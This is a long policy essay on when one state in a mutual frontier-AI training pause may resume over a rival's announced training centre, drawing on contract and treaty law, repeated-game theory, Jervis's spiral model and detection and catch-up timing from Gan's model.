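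### The courier who sued early

Businesses do not always have to wait as long as Hungary did. Williston's *The Law of Contracts* describes how Edgar De la Tour hired Albert Hochster as a courier for three months from 1 June 1852. On 11 May De la Tour wrote that he no longer wanted him. Hochster sued on 22 May, and De la Tour's lawyers objected that nobody could have broken the contract before June.

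In *Hochster v De La Tour*, decided in June 1853, the Queen's Bench ruled for the courier. According to the summary in vLex's *Albert Hochster v Edgar Frederick De la Tour*, a party can break an agreement before the time for performing it, for example by making itself unable to perform. Lord Campbell, who delivered the judgment, gave the example of a man who promises to marry a woman on a future day and marries somebody else first. An outright refusal, such as De la Tour's letter, has the same effect. Campbell's practical reason was that Hochster would otherwise have had to turn down other work and stay ready for a trip that was not going to happen.

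In law, an anticipatory breach is a clear sign, before performance is due, that a party will not keep its obligation. Mitchell, in *Hochster v De La Tour (1853)*, calls the rule on such breaches "both simple and radical" and says it lets the innocent party stop performing its side of the contract and sue at once. Critics have objected mainly to the right to sue at once, since it seems odd to award damages in May for a promise due to be performed in June. A needs only the right to stop performing, because resuming would mean no longer keeping its side of the pause.

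But the refusal has to be clear. Casebriefs' *Hochster v. De La Tour*, a guide for law students, says a party may sue early if it receives "clear notice of repudiation". Hochster would probably have lost if De la Tour had written only that he might prefer to travel alone.

B's announcement resembles that weaker letter. B has said it will open a training centre, but not that it will do any forbidden training, so it could do everything it has announced and still keep the pause. B would also still be able to comply after opening the centre.

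A would be in a much better position if B said, "We will begin pretraining our next frontier model there on opening day, whatever we pledged." That is a clear refusal under the courier rule. It might also be a repudiation under Article 60, and then even treaty law might not require A to wait for the run. Czechoslovakia never made such a statement to Hungary. It maintained that the 1977 treaty was still in force and that Hungary was the party breaking it. The Danube judgment therefore does not settle what happens when a government openly renounces its promise in advance.

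### Demanding an answer

A party that is worried but has heard no clear refusal faces an awkward choice. If it stops performing, it may turn out to be the one in breach. If it carries on, it may lose everything it puts into the contract. Section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every American state has adopted, offers another option. The version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-609* begins with the first three of these steps, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-609* gives the fourth:

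1. A party has "reasonable grounds for insecurity" about whether the other will perform.
2. It demands adequate assurance of performance in writing.
3. Until it receives that assurance, it may suspend its own performance if this is commercially reasonable.
4. If the demand was justified and the other party gives no adequate assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, it has repudiated the contract.

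The worry does not have to come from anything the other party did under the contract. Feed & Grain's *Avoiding a bumper harvest train wreck*, an article for grain traders, quotes court rulings that "outside circumstances may be sufficient". It adds that the demand must be clear enough that the other side knows what will happen if it does not answer.

A vague plan can therefore justify a demand even though it is not a refusal. If B planned a training centre much larger than it seems to need for permitted work, a reasonable government would have grounds for concern. B would then have to explain the centre's purpose, or its silence would count against it. The three naval powers tried something similar in 1938 when they asked Japan about its battleships.

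Whether an assurance is adequate depends partly on who gives it. According to the Code's official comments, a promise to do better may be enough from a seller with a good reputation, while one known for cutting corners may have to provide a guarantee. If B has kept its earlier promises and inspectors have found nothing suspicious, A might accept a written statement of what the centre is for. If B has hidden work before, another promise adds little, and A could reasonably ask for something that B would be reluctant to give if it meant to cheat, such as permanent access for inspectors.

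Section 2-609 covers only sales of goods, although New York's highest court extended the idea to a long-term electricity contract in 1998. English law has no general equivalent. The United Nations convention on international sales of goods, to which both the United States and China belong, lets a party suspend performance if it becomes apparent that the other will not perform a substantial part of its obligations. The suspending party must give notice immediately and must continue performing if the other provides adequate assurance. "Apparent" seems to require more evidence than "reasonable grounds for insecurity", so B's announcement might justify a demand for assurance under the American rule but not a suspension under the international one.

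The right to suspend performance while waiting for an answer suits merchants better than states in a pause. A merchant who holds back a shipment for 30 days can send it later. But for A, suspending performance means resuming covered training, and 30 days of that would improve its models and meet B's condition for resuming too. A pledge could include the same demand for an answer and deadline but require A to stay paused until the deadline passes.

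One draft AI treaty has a much shorter deadline. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let any party raise a concern, even about an ambiguous situation. The other party would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that didn't settle the matter, the complaint would go to an executive council, which could order an inspection of the suspected site, but only by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also has no provision that treats an unanswered concern as a repudiation.

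In more serious cases, Scher and colleagues would let states act before a breach occurs. Their draft permits "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that someone "imminently intends" to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions range from seizing chips to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, but they do not include resuming one's own training.

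### Leaving without accusing anybody

Many arms treaties let a state leave if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the state itself decides, it does not have to identify a breach or prove its case to the other parties or to a court.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed exit terms in arms control and environmental treaties as possible models for limits on AI. None of the treaties specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end. They dealt mainly with a single state that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose. These are some of the terms:

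| Treaty | Reason required | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 3 months |
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Extraordinary events | 6 months |
| New START, its successor, 2010 | Extraordinary events | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | None | 1 year, after the first three years |
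| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Extraordinary events | 12 months, longer if the state is at war |

The United States invoked the ABM Treaty's exit clause in December 2001 and left the following June. Finke quotes President George W. Bush as saying that the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Bush did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty, and the threat he described came mostly from elsewhere. The United States had stayed in the treaty when the Soviet Union built an illegal radar, and Russia had committed no comparable breach before the withdrawal. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and, the day after it took effect, declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another nuclear treaty.

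Other states can still dispute a withdrawal. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise that withdrawal. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. Scher and colleagues cite this precedent to argue that a state that leaves an AI agreement should remain subject to protective actions.

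Finke rates such clauses highly for preserving sovereignty. He rates them poorly as a guide to whether AI has become safe enough to develop, and also because it is hard to tell whether a state has met the condition. He still recommends including one, with four months' notice, because a state outside the agreement might catch up. He would leave it out if no outside state could.

Scher and colleagues keep an exit clause but make it almost useless to a government that wants to resume development. A departing state must give 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Hungary's treaty had no exit clause, so Hungary could leave only on the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention.

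### Applying the rules to B's training centre

Suppose B announces its centre on 1 January, the centre will open a year later, and B says nothing more. Suppose also that the pause has an exit clause like the ABM Treaty's.

| Rule | What A needs | What A may do in January |
|---|---|---|
| Article 60 | A covered run, or perhaps an open repudiation | Prepare and protest, but not resume |
| Hochster | A clear refusal by B, or proof that B has made itself unable to comply | The same |
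| Section 2-609 | Reasonable grounds for insecurity | Demand assurance, and treat silence as repudiation by early February |
| Extraordinary events | Its own decision that its supreme interests are in danger | Give notice, and resume in July |

The exit clause requires the least evidence. In this example, it would let A begin covered training six months before B's centre could train anything. A's notice would itself be an announcement of future training, and B would then have to decide whether to wait for July or prepare its own exit. B would have better evidence about A's intentions than A had about B's.

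A demand for assurance fits the facts best. By early February, A would have either an answer or a reason to treat B as having renounced the pause, and B's centre would still be almost 11 months from opening. B could still answer falsely, so A would have to judge the answer by what inspectors could check.

### If the pause is only a pledge

Everything so far assumes that the pause is a legal agreement. Two rivals might prefer a political pledge, a public promise that neither intends to be legally binding. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 worked roughly like this. Under such a pledge, A could resume the day after B's announcement without violating the law of treaties, although it might still damage its reputation and lose the pause.

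A government's public promise can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its leaders had publicly said the tests would stop and the judges concluded that they meant to be bound. If A and B want a purely political pause, they should say so in the text.

A legally binding pause would not guarantee a useful ruling either. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Hungary and Slovakia did consent, but the court ruled more than five years after Hungary's notice of termination, when the Danube had already been running through the canal for almost five years.

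The legal rules are still useful to whoever drafts the pledge. The Danube case shows that the text should specify whether building a training centre is a breach or only the training run is. Hochster suggests defining which statements amount to renouncing the pause, and section 2-609 suggests setting a deadline for answering questions. Drafters also need to decide whether a party may leave on its own judgement, and any restriction has to be written into the text. Hungary had to stay in a treaty that said nothing about leaving, but either party can leave a political pledge at any time if the pledge doesn't address it.

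## What is lost by resuming over a plan that is never carried out?

If B's investors never build the training centre, or build it and serve only old models there, A has ended the pause for nothing. The cost of that mistake depends mainly on how dangerous and expensive a race would be, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked with assumed numbers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled two countries that agree to halt capability research while continuing safety research. Each country ends up with one of four payoffs:

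| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country advances and the other never answers | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each calculation starts with the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is 90 per cent if neither country advances, 80 per cent if one does and 60 per cent if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control, roughly the power that comes with leading in AI, is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless only one advances. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2. Gan writes that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence, and calls the other figures illustrative too.

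If a false alarm restarts the race, each country's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0. Of that 1.5 loss, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from development costs that the pause had saved. This calculation goes slightly beyond the model, because Gan assumes that every report of a rival's advance is true.

The loss looks worse if the countries have already paid for monitoring. At the start of Gan's example, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country about 0.86. A country that pays this and then races over a false alarm is left with 0.14, compared with 1.0 if it had never agreed to pause.

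People who disagree about AI will put different numbers in the table. Somebody who thinks a race is no more dangerous than a pause would count only the 0.6 in development costs as a loss. Somebody who thinks a pause delays valuable medicines and products would raise the cost of pausing. If that cost rose above 1.7, A would be better off racing and would lose nothing from a false alarm, but Gan excludes this case by assuming that pausing has a lower cost than developing. In Gan's own simulations, however, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent after a three-year mutual pause. With those risks in the table, each country would lose about 2.9 from a false alarm.

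The simulations also suggest that the loss depends on when the false alarm comes. A mutual pause with safety research brings the risk down to 27 per cent if it lasts 12 months and 7 per cent if it lasts 24. If A ends a two-year pause after one year over an empty building, the risk rises by 20 percentage points, from 7 to 27 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing very advanced AI also ends the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 per cent risk, against 99 per cent in a race, so ending the pause over a false alarm adds much less to the risk.

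In Gan's game, a country that has started to advance cannot stop again, but real governments could. If A discovered after a month that B had built nothing on its site, both sides might halt their training and lose only that month. However, simple reciprocity is bad at restoring a pause.

### Copying each other's mistakes

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. It won two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which each program always had accurate information about the other's moves.

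Suppose A mistakes B's cooperation for cheating. A cheats in the next round while B cooperates. In the round after that, each copies the other's last move, so B cheats and A cooperates. They keep taking turns cheating until one of them makes another mistake, which may restore cooperation or may leave both cheating in every round.

If each player copies wrongly with probability p, the chance that a player is cooperating n rounds after a clean start is

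½ + ½(1 − 2p)ⁿ.

With a 1 per cent error rate, cooperation falls to 91 per cent after 10 rounds, 68 per cent after 50 and 57 per cent after 100. A lower error rate slows the decline, but any steady rate eventually brings cooperation down to 50 per cent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains, the players' average payoff then approaches what they would get by choosing at random. With the usual payoffs of 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for being cheated, that average is 2.25 a round, compared with 3 under full cooperation. With Gan's payoffs, it is about 1.8, compared with 2.5.

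The remedy is to let some apparent offences pass. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that a player can do this without inviting exploitation, provided it does not forgive too often. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cheats once gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the other retaliates. Retaliating two-thirds of the time is just enough to cancel the gain, so the other player can forgive one offence in three. A player who cheats in every round would be deterred even at a forgiveness rate of one in two, so the single offence sets the limit. (The encyclopedia prints 25 per cent, but its own formula gives a third, as does Discover's *Forgiveness Math*.)

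By the same formula, A could forgive about 63 per cent of apparent offences under Gan's payoffs, because a cheater gains only 0.7 from cheating once and loses 1.9 when punished for it.

People also seem to do well with some patience. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the experimenters sometimes changed a player's intended move. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the successful players did not retaliate for a first defection. In a computer tournament with a 10 per cent chance of error, tit for tat came sixth out of 21. The programs that beat it included one that retaliated only after two defections in a row and two that used the whole record to try to estimate how the opponent responded to them.

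But patience can be exploited. A program that ignored every isolated offence finished only 24th in Axelrod's second tournament, because some opponents learned to cheat every other round. Discover points out that a player should not let its opponent know exactly when it will forgive, which is difficult with a written pledge. If A and B publicly agreed to overlook one unauthorised training run a year, each could plan on having one. Forgiveness also helps only when errors are fairly rare. If A's information about B were little better than a coin toss, copying B would be pointless and A would do best to cheat.

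### How a pause differs from a repeated game

In the repeated game, every round offers the same payoffs, and the damage from a bad round ends with that round. But if B stops training after a covered training run, it still has the model, and its researchers still know how they made it. A country that forgave one apparent offence in three might forgive the one that decided the contest, so Molander's rate is not a sensible policy for actual training runs.

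Announcements are easier to forgive because they come before any offence. Molander's players have to be generous about moves that may be real cheating. If B has only said that it will open a training centre, A gives up much less by waiting. A can also ask questions or send inspectors before it decides, which the players in the tournaments could not do because they had to move at once.

In a pause between A and B, B can influence A's mistakes because it chooses what to announce and may know which phrases A's analysts find alarming or soothing. B's long-term record is therefore more useful to A than its latest speech. A could check how many of its earlier plans B carried out and whether those plans stayed within the pledge.

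A government that resumes by mistake can also make amends, which the simplest strategies don't allow. The encyclopedia describes work by the economist Robert Sugden on players who know when they have erred and atone by cooperating more than usual afterwards. If A found that it had resumed over a site that was still empty, it could stop first and stay stopped while B finished any training it had started in response. Most politicians would be reluctant to defend that at home. Gan expects that regularly renewing an agreement could make cooperation easier, because each side has more to gain from the other's future good behaviour, but that false reports of cheating could make it harder.

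### Frightened rivals and ambitious ones

A single false alarm can grow into a lasting race even if neither side makes another mistake about the facts. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes how this happens. In Jervis's spiral model, a state arms because it is afraid. It knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too, so when the rival arms in reply, the first state sees no innocent explanation. The rival reasons the same way. Both end up with more weapons and less security, and each has good evidence that the other is hostile.

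This applies to B's 300-billion-dollar pledge. A resumes because it thinks B is about to train. B knows that it had planned only to serve customers, so it concludes that A had wanted to resume all along and used the pledge as an excuse. When B then resumes too, A's analysts believe they predicted it. Their false alarm now looks like a correct warning, so nobody in A has much reason to admit the mistake and propose stopping again.

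Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model, in which one state really does want to expand and tests how much the others will tolerate. If they hold back, it takes their restraint for weakness and goes further. The usual example is Britain and France's concessions to Hitler in the 1930s. A firm response may stop an ambitious rival, but it confirms a frightened one's fears. Reassurance can calm a frightened rival but encourage an ambitious one. A therefore needs some view of what B wants before choosing a response, and a national AI plan could reflect either ambition or fear. The scares over German battleships in 1909 and Soviet missiles around 1960 fit the spiral model fairly well, whereas Japan's secrecy about its battleships fits the deterrence model better.

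In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that fear does less damage when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Data centres are hard to classify this way because the same chips can serve customers or train models. Inspectors who could see what the chips were doing would help A tell a frightened rival from an ambitious one, and might do more to prevent a spiral than friendly statements would.

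### A convenient excuse

The discussion so far assumes that A would rather keep the pause, but under Gan's payoffs each country has a reason to leave it. A gets 2.5 if both pause and 3.2 if it advances and B does not respond, so A may welcome an ambiguous announcement from B as a reason to resume.

B would find it hard not to respond if A resumed openly, though. A gains 0.7 if B stays paused and loses 1.5 if B resumes too, so resuming is worthwhile for A only if it is more than 68 per cent sure that B will stay paused. A good excuse makes that more likely. While A trained, B's government might spend weeks arguing about whether its own announcement had caused the trouble, or other countries might blame B and press it not to escalate.

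Khrushchev had decided to resume testing weeks before the Soviet Union listed its grievances in August 1961, which shows how easily a government can find an excuse to leave a pause. A stricter trigger would have made it harder to present his decision as a response to somebody else's conduct. A loose trigger, such as "any plan that threatens the balance", would give a government in that position a legal-sounding reason whenever it wanted one, since each side can always point to some plan.

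A's government may also be divided. The payoffs are for whole countries, but a laboratory that has lost money during the pause, a chip supplier, or an official whose programme the pause suspended may gain from a restart even if the country loses 1.5. None of them can resume on the government's behalf, but they can try to frighten it into resuming.

### Provoking a conflict by talk alone

*Arms Races and Negotiations* showed how two rivals might calm each other by talking. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012), a later paper by the same authors, asks what a third person could do to such rivals. Each leader again has a private cost of arming and becomes readier to arm the more he expects the other to. Before the leaders choose whether to arm, an extremist who knows the first leader's cost makes a public statement. He can only talk, and everybody knows that he wants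 the first leader to arm.

It seems that both leaders should ignore him. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which they don't:

1. The extremist speaks only if the first leader is a "weak moderate", who would stay unarmed in normal times but would arm out of fear.
2. The second leader works out that a provocation means the first will now arm, so he arms too unless his own costs are very high.
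3. The first leader expects this and arms, which proves the second leader right.

If the first leader is certain to arm anyway, or certain not to, the extremist keeps quiet because provoking the other side would gain him nothing. His silence also does harm, because the second leader infers from it that the first is not a weak moderate. That rules out some of the kinds of leader who would have stayed peaceful, so the second leader becomes more suspicious than if there had been no extremist.

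Suppose that each leader's cost of arming is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, that arming alone gains 2, and that staying unarmed against an armed rival loses 6. Without an extremist, neither leader arms in 44 per cent of cases and both arm in 11 per cent. With an extremist, those figures are 36 and 18 per cent, although he speaks in only about a tenth of cases. Leaders of every type, including the most aggressive, would be better off without him.

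Baliga and Sjöström consider why the leaders do not agree to disregard the provocation. An appeal for calm proves nothing, for the reason Aumann gave about the two hunters. A leader who proposes calm may also seem to be setting a trap, and one who fails to react may lose office. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of the hostage crisis in Iran.

In a pause, the extremist could be the chief executive of A's largest laboratory. He has met enough ministers to know that they will keep the pause unless they become frightened. He says on television that B's new centre is obviously for frontier training, though he may know nothing about it. B's government thinks this well-connected man is preparing the public for a restart, and tells its own laboratories to get ready. A's ministers learn of this and now have a real reason to worry. Exposing the executive's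 financial interest would not necessarily help, because in the model everyone knows the extremist's motives from the beginning.

A laboratory in B that wants its own government to end the pause may publish an aggressive roadmap to provoke A into resuming. If A did resume, it would give the laboratory what it wanted and weaken the officials in B who had argued for restraint.

But A can't dismiss every warning from somebody who stands to profit. The executive might have seen B's chip orders, whereas the extremist in the model knows nothing about the other country. Provocation can also fail. Baliga and Sjöström find that an extremist who doesn't know what his own leader is thinking does best when tension is already high. At calmer times, he may cause only the other side to arm.

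#### Would this work on rivals in a pause?

The extremist's method depends on leaders who want to match each other. Without monitoring, the countries in Gan's model do not want to, because each does better by advancing whatever the other does. The extremist therefore has nobody to provoke. Monitoring changes this. Suppose that when a country advances, there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival finds out in time and restarts.

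| | If the rival pauses | If the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from pausing | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Payoff from advancing | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Each country now prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to advance if it expects the other to advance. A provocateur could therefore end a working pause by convincing one country that the other is about to advance.

With other payoffs, a leader would do the opposite and back down when he expects his rival to be tough. According to *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016), this happens if conflict is very damaging or moving first brings little advantage. Fear then makes cautious leaders give way, which emboldens aggressive ones, much as in Jervis's deterrence model. A provocateur's talk has no effect in this case, but a peace campaigner's talk makes his own leader more restrained and the rival more aggressive.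 Governments that thought a race would probably end in catastrophe might behave like this, and A would then have less to fear from hawkish executives and more from looking too eager for peace.

### Punishing the rival for speaking

Suppose A and B agree that either may resume if the other announces a large AI project. B's government would quickly tell its companies to stop announcing such projects, but the companies would keep planning them. A laboratory might apply for permits through a subsidiary with an inconspicuous name, describe a training centre as "regional cloud capacity", or wait until the building was finished before mentioning it.

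Companies that meant to comply would also have to keep quiet about their plans, because even a laboratory that planned only to serve customers could set off A's trigger by saying so too enthusiastically. A could then no longer treat silence as a sign that a laboratory planned to cheat. It would also lose the dates, sites and partners that companies now disclose voluntarily, which help inspectors decide where to look.

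A rule that punished announcements would also strengthen the excuse Japan's navy minister gave in 1936, that publishing plans starts a race. Both honest and dishonest governments could use that excuse.

Inspectors would have to spend more to make up for the lost information. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and spends 0.86 on monitoring at the start. If monitoring cost twice as much, it would come to 1.72, more than the gain, and neither country would sign. Nobody knows how much of A's monitoring depends on what B's companies say in public, so this shows only that the margin could be thin. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures a rival can also endanger the state that provides it. Gan's monitoring costs don't include that danger. If B also risked losing the pause every time it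 disclosed something, it would have even less reason to be open.

The effect would probably be uneven. Developers have to raise money and apply for electricity, and a gigawatt campus is visible to satellites even if no one announces it. A laboratory can hide its roadmap or research plan simply by not publishing it. A might therefore keep learning about buildings, which are weak evidence of covered training, while losing the statements that come closest to describing that training.

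If A had to ignore announcements altogether, B could prepare openly without breaching the pledge. It could announce that it was building a training centre, which would attract investors, then hire the engineers, install the fastest links between chips and write the software. By the time A was allowed to object, B might only need to give the order to start. An ambitious government of the kind Jervis described would also notice that A had let every step pass.

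That is a good argument for paying attention to B's plans, but a weaker argument for resuming over them. While the pause continued, A could ask what the centre was for, send inspectors, or make similar preparations of its own. Preparations carry some of the same risk as resuming, because B would see A hiring engineers and installing chips and would have to decide whether A still meant to keep its word.

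## What is lost by waiting for training or a finished model?

If A ignores B's announcements and resumes only when it finds forbidden training, it avoids false alarms but gives B a head start. In Gan's game, never answering a rival's advance is the worst of the four outcomes. Whether A can answer in time depends on how long each side takes. B, training in secret, needs a certain number of months to reach the level at which A stopped, which is its catch-up time. A needs some months to find out, and then some more to get its laboratories back to full speed. A is still ahead when it gets going again only if

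detection time + restart delay < catch-up time.

If B needs 12 months to catch up and A needs 3 to restart, A has a 9-month response window in which to notice.

Gan adds an exception for a pause with a fixed end. If only four months remain, slow detection matters less, because A will resume work when the pause ends whatever its inspectors find. To stay ahead afterwards, A has to advance at least as fast as B's own research. In Gan's scenario this is easy, because it would take less than 1 per cent of A's computing capacity.

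### Why catch-up time shrinks during a pause

In Gan's model, B starts six months behind A and can advance by doing its own research or by learning from A's more advanced models, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, however many chips B has. B's own research gets faster as its computing capacity grows.

A pause that both sides keep freezes the gap between their models, but it doesn't stop either side from installing chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, and that four times the capacity makes research twice as fast. B's potential research speed therefore doubles every year, even while B keeps its promise to do none. If B starts to cheat after two years, it has the same models as before but can do its own research four times as fast. Its overall speed at the start is only about 55 per cent higher, because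 diffusion supplied 81 per cent of its original speed and has not changed. But B closes the last part of the gap much faster, because there is little left to copy by then and its progress depends mostly on its own research.

| Month in which B starts secret training | Catch-up time (months) | Time to detect it if A needs 3 months to restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 9.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 7.25 |
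| 12 | 8.61 | 5.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 4.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 2.74 |

Somebody who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change over those two years.

The starting figures are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In August 2026, that paper put the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimated that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted.

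### The 6.89-month limit

Monitoring may become too expensive well before catch-up time runs out. In Gan's model, inspectors find evidence of cheating at random, and the two countries pay for how often they do so on average. With Gan's payoffs, B has no reason to cheat if A has at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it within the response window. For a window of w months, that takes

0.383 / w

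findings a month. The most either country would pay for is 0.0556 a month, or one finding every 18 months. The two figures meet when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to the countries that pay for it.

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, but that month is the limit only if A can restart instantly. With a restart delay of one month, the limit comes in month 14.8, and with two months, in month 10.9. Gan doesn't give a figure for a three-month delay, but interpolating between the catch-up times in the table puts the limit at roughly month 7.

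The date also depends heavily on the other assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last until month 31.8. If computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to month 10.9. Gan also assumes that B always has 12 months to respond to cheating by A. If that window shrinks as A's computing capacity grows, the limit may come as early as month 12.4. Gan presents these dates as consequences of the chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

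A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a government that calculates as Gan's governments do, but one that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success. A cautious government would want that chance to be lower, but by Gan's formula, cutting it to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to buy.

### A project announced in month 12

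In month 12 of the pause, B announces a training centre that will open in month 24. A decides to wait. B starts a covered run on the day the centre opens, when its catch-up time is 5.74 months.

| Detection time (months) | Restart delay (months) | Total | Is A still ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes, by about three weeks |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | No, it is about a week late |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes, by about three weeks |

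A could easily make the mistake of planning with B's catch-up time in the month of the announcement. In month 12, that time is 8.61 months, which seems to give A's inspectors more than five months to find a run. By the time the centre opens, they have less than three. Gan makes a similar point about inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating. They would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if B began cheating in month 12, it could overtake A before they reported anything.

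Two months is also a hard target for detection. With the most monitoring Gan's countries would pay for, A would have about a 14 per cent chance of finding the run within 2.74 months. An average detection time of two months would take nine times as much monitoring. Real inspectors might do much better at an announced site, since they would know where to look and could arrive before it opened. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could begin physical inspections at once, counting chips and setting up cameras, if the host country let them in. Most of the other methods they survey would first need years of research.

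#### More chips, or the ones B already has

The 5.74-month estimate is based on B's computing capacity growing at its usual rate, but a very large project could add to that growth. If the new centre doubled B's capacity on the day it opened, B would be where it would otherwise have been six months later, and its catch-up time would fall to about 4.6 months. A would then be too late even if detection took two months and restarting took three.

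B also doesn't have to wait for the centre. It could start in month 12 in data centres it already owns, while A's inspectors watch the building site. A would have more time, because catch-up takes 8.61 months at that point, but it might not know where to look. B could also prepare quietly beforehand, as the Soviet Union did before its 1961 nuclear tests.

Scher and Thiergart warn that secret data centres may be hard to find. They would put more effort into tracking chips, because few companies make them. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. An announcement can therefore draw A's attention away from the place where B has already begun.

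### Waiting for the finished model

If A waits even longer, until B has finished a model as good as A's best, the catch-up time is over and A still has to restart. Faster inspectors would not help, because B has caught up as soon as it has the model. A might want to wait that long because a training run can fail and a finished model can be tested.

A weaker model might give some warning. Suppose B's first run takes three months and produces a model better than B's old ones but worse than A's. If A learns of it the day the run ends and needs three months to restart, the total is six months, which is just too long in month 24. A would have been in time if it had responded two months into the run.

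Waiting for a public release would be worse. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, although Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. A laboratory that was breaking a pledge would have good reason to keep its model private and could use it to speed up its own research.

A doesn't gain much by waiting for the finished model, either. It learns how good B's model is, but B already broke the pledge when it began training. If A can detect the start of training, that is a much better point to wait for than the end.

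### The case for acting before training starts

In the rival deployment problem, A is more than 75 per cent sure that B will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and believes that this would threaten its values or security. A could accept B's deployment, which avoids a conflict but leaves B to decide how carefully to proceed and what the system is for. A could threaten B with sanctions or worse, but the dispute might escalate. Or the two could agree on safety tests and permitted uses before B deploys anything. An agreement seems the least bad option, if each side can check that the other is keeping it. It has to come early, because B would have little reason to bargain once its system was working.

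This is a good argument for early talks, but A could hold those talks without resuming. The argument also depends on A knowing what B's programme can do, and after an announcement A usually knows only what B has said.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for stronger measures in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think a rival's vastly superior AI system would endanger a state whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They therefore expect each major power to threaten to disable such a project before it is finished, and think the threat might be enough to stop anyone from trying. They have little faith in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on itself.

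If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, A could be slower to respond in one respect. A government that could stop B's project at any time before completion would not have to restart its own laboratories to be safe. But it would still have to find the project in time, and using force against another major power could start a war. Their approach also makes false alarms more dangerous. They write that a state should expect to lose a project if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk, and an announcement might be enough to create that belief. They want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, partly through inspections, but this would be hard to do from outside a centre like B's.

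In the month-12 example, A has a more modest reason to act early. If A expects to need three months for detection and three for restarting, it knows a year in advance that it will be too late. It can use that year to shorten the restart by a month or to get inspectors into the centre before it opens. Either would bring the six-month total below 5.74 months without any covered training.

### How much does the follower copy?

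The catch-up times above already allow for the follower slowing down as it gets close to a leader that has stopped. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. People often confuse the two, and the second is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast. In Gan's scenario, the first is six months and the second is 12 months.

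The difference comes from diffusion. In a simplified version where B's own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,

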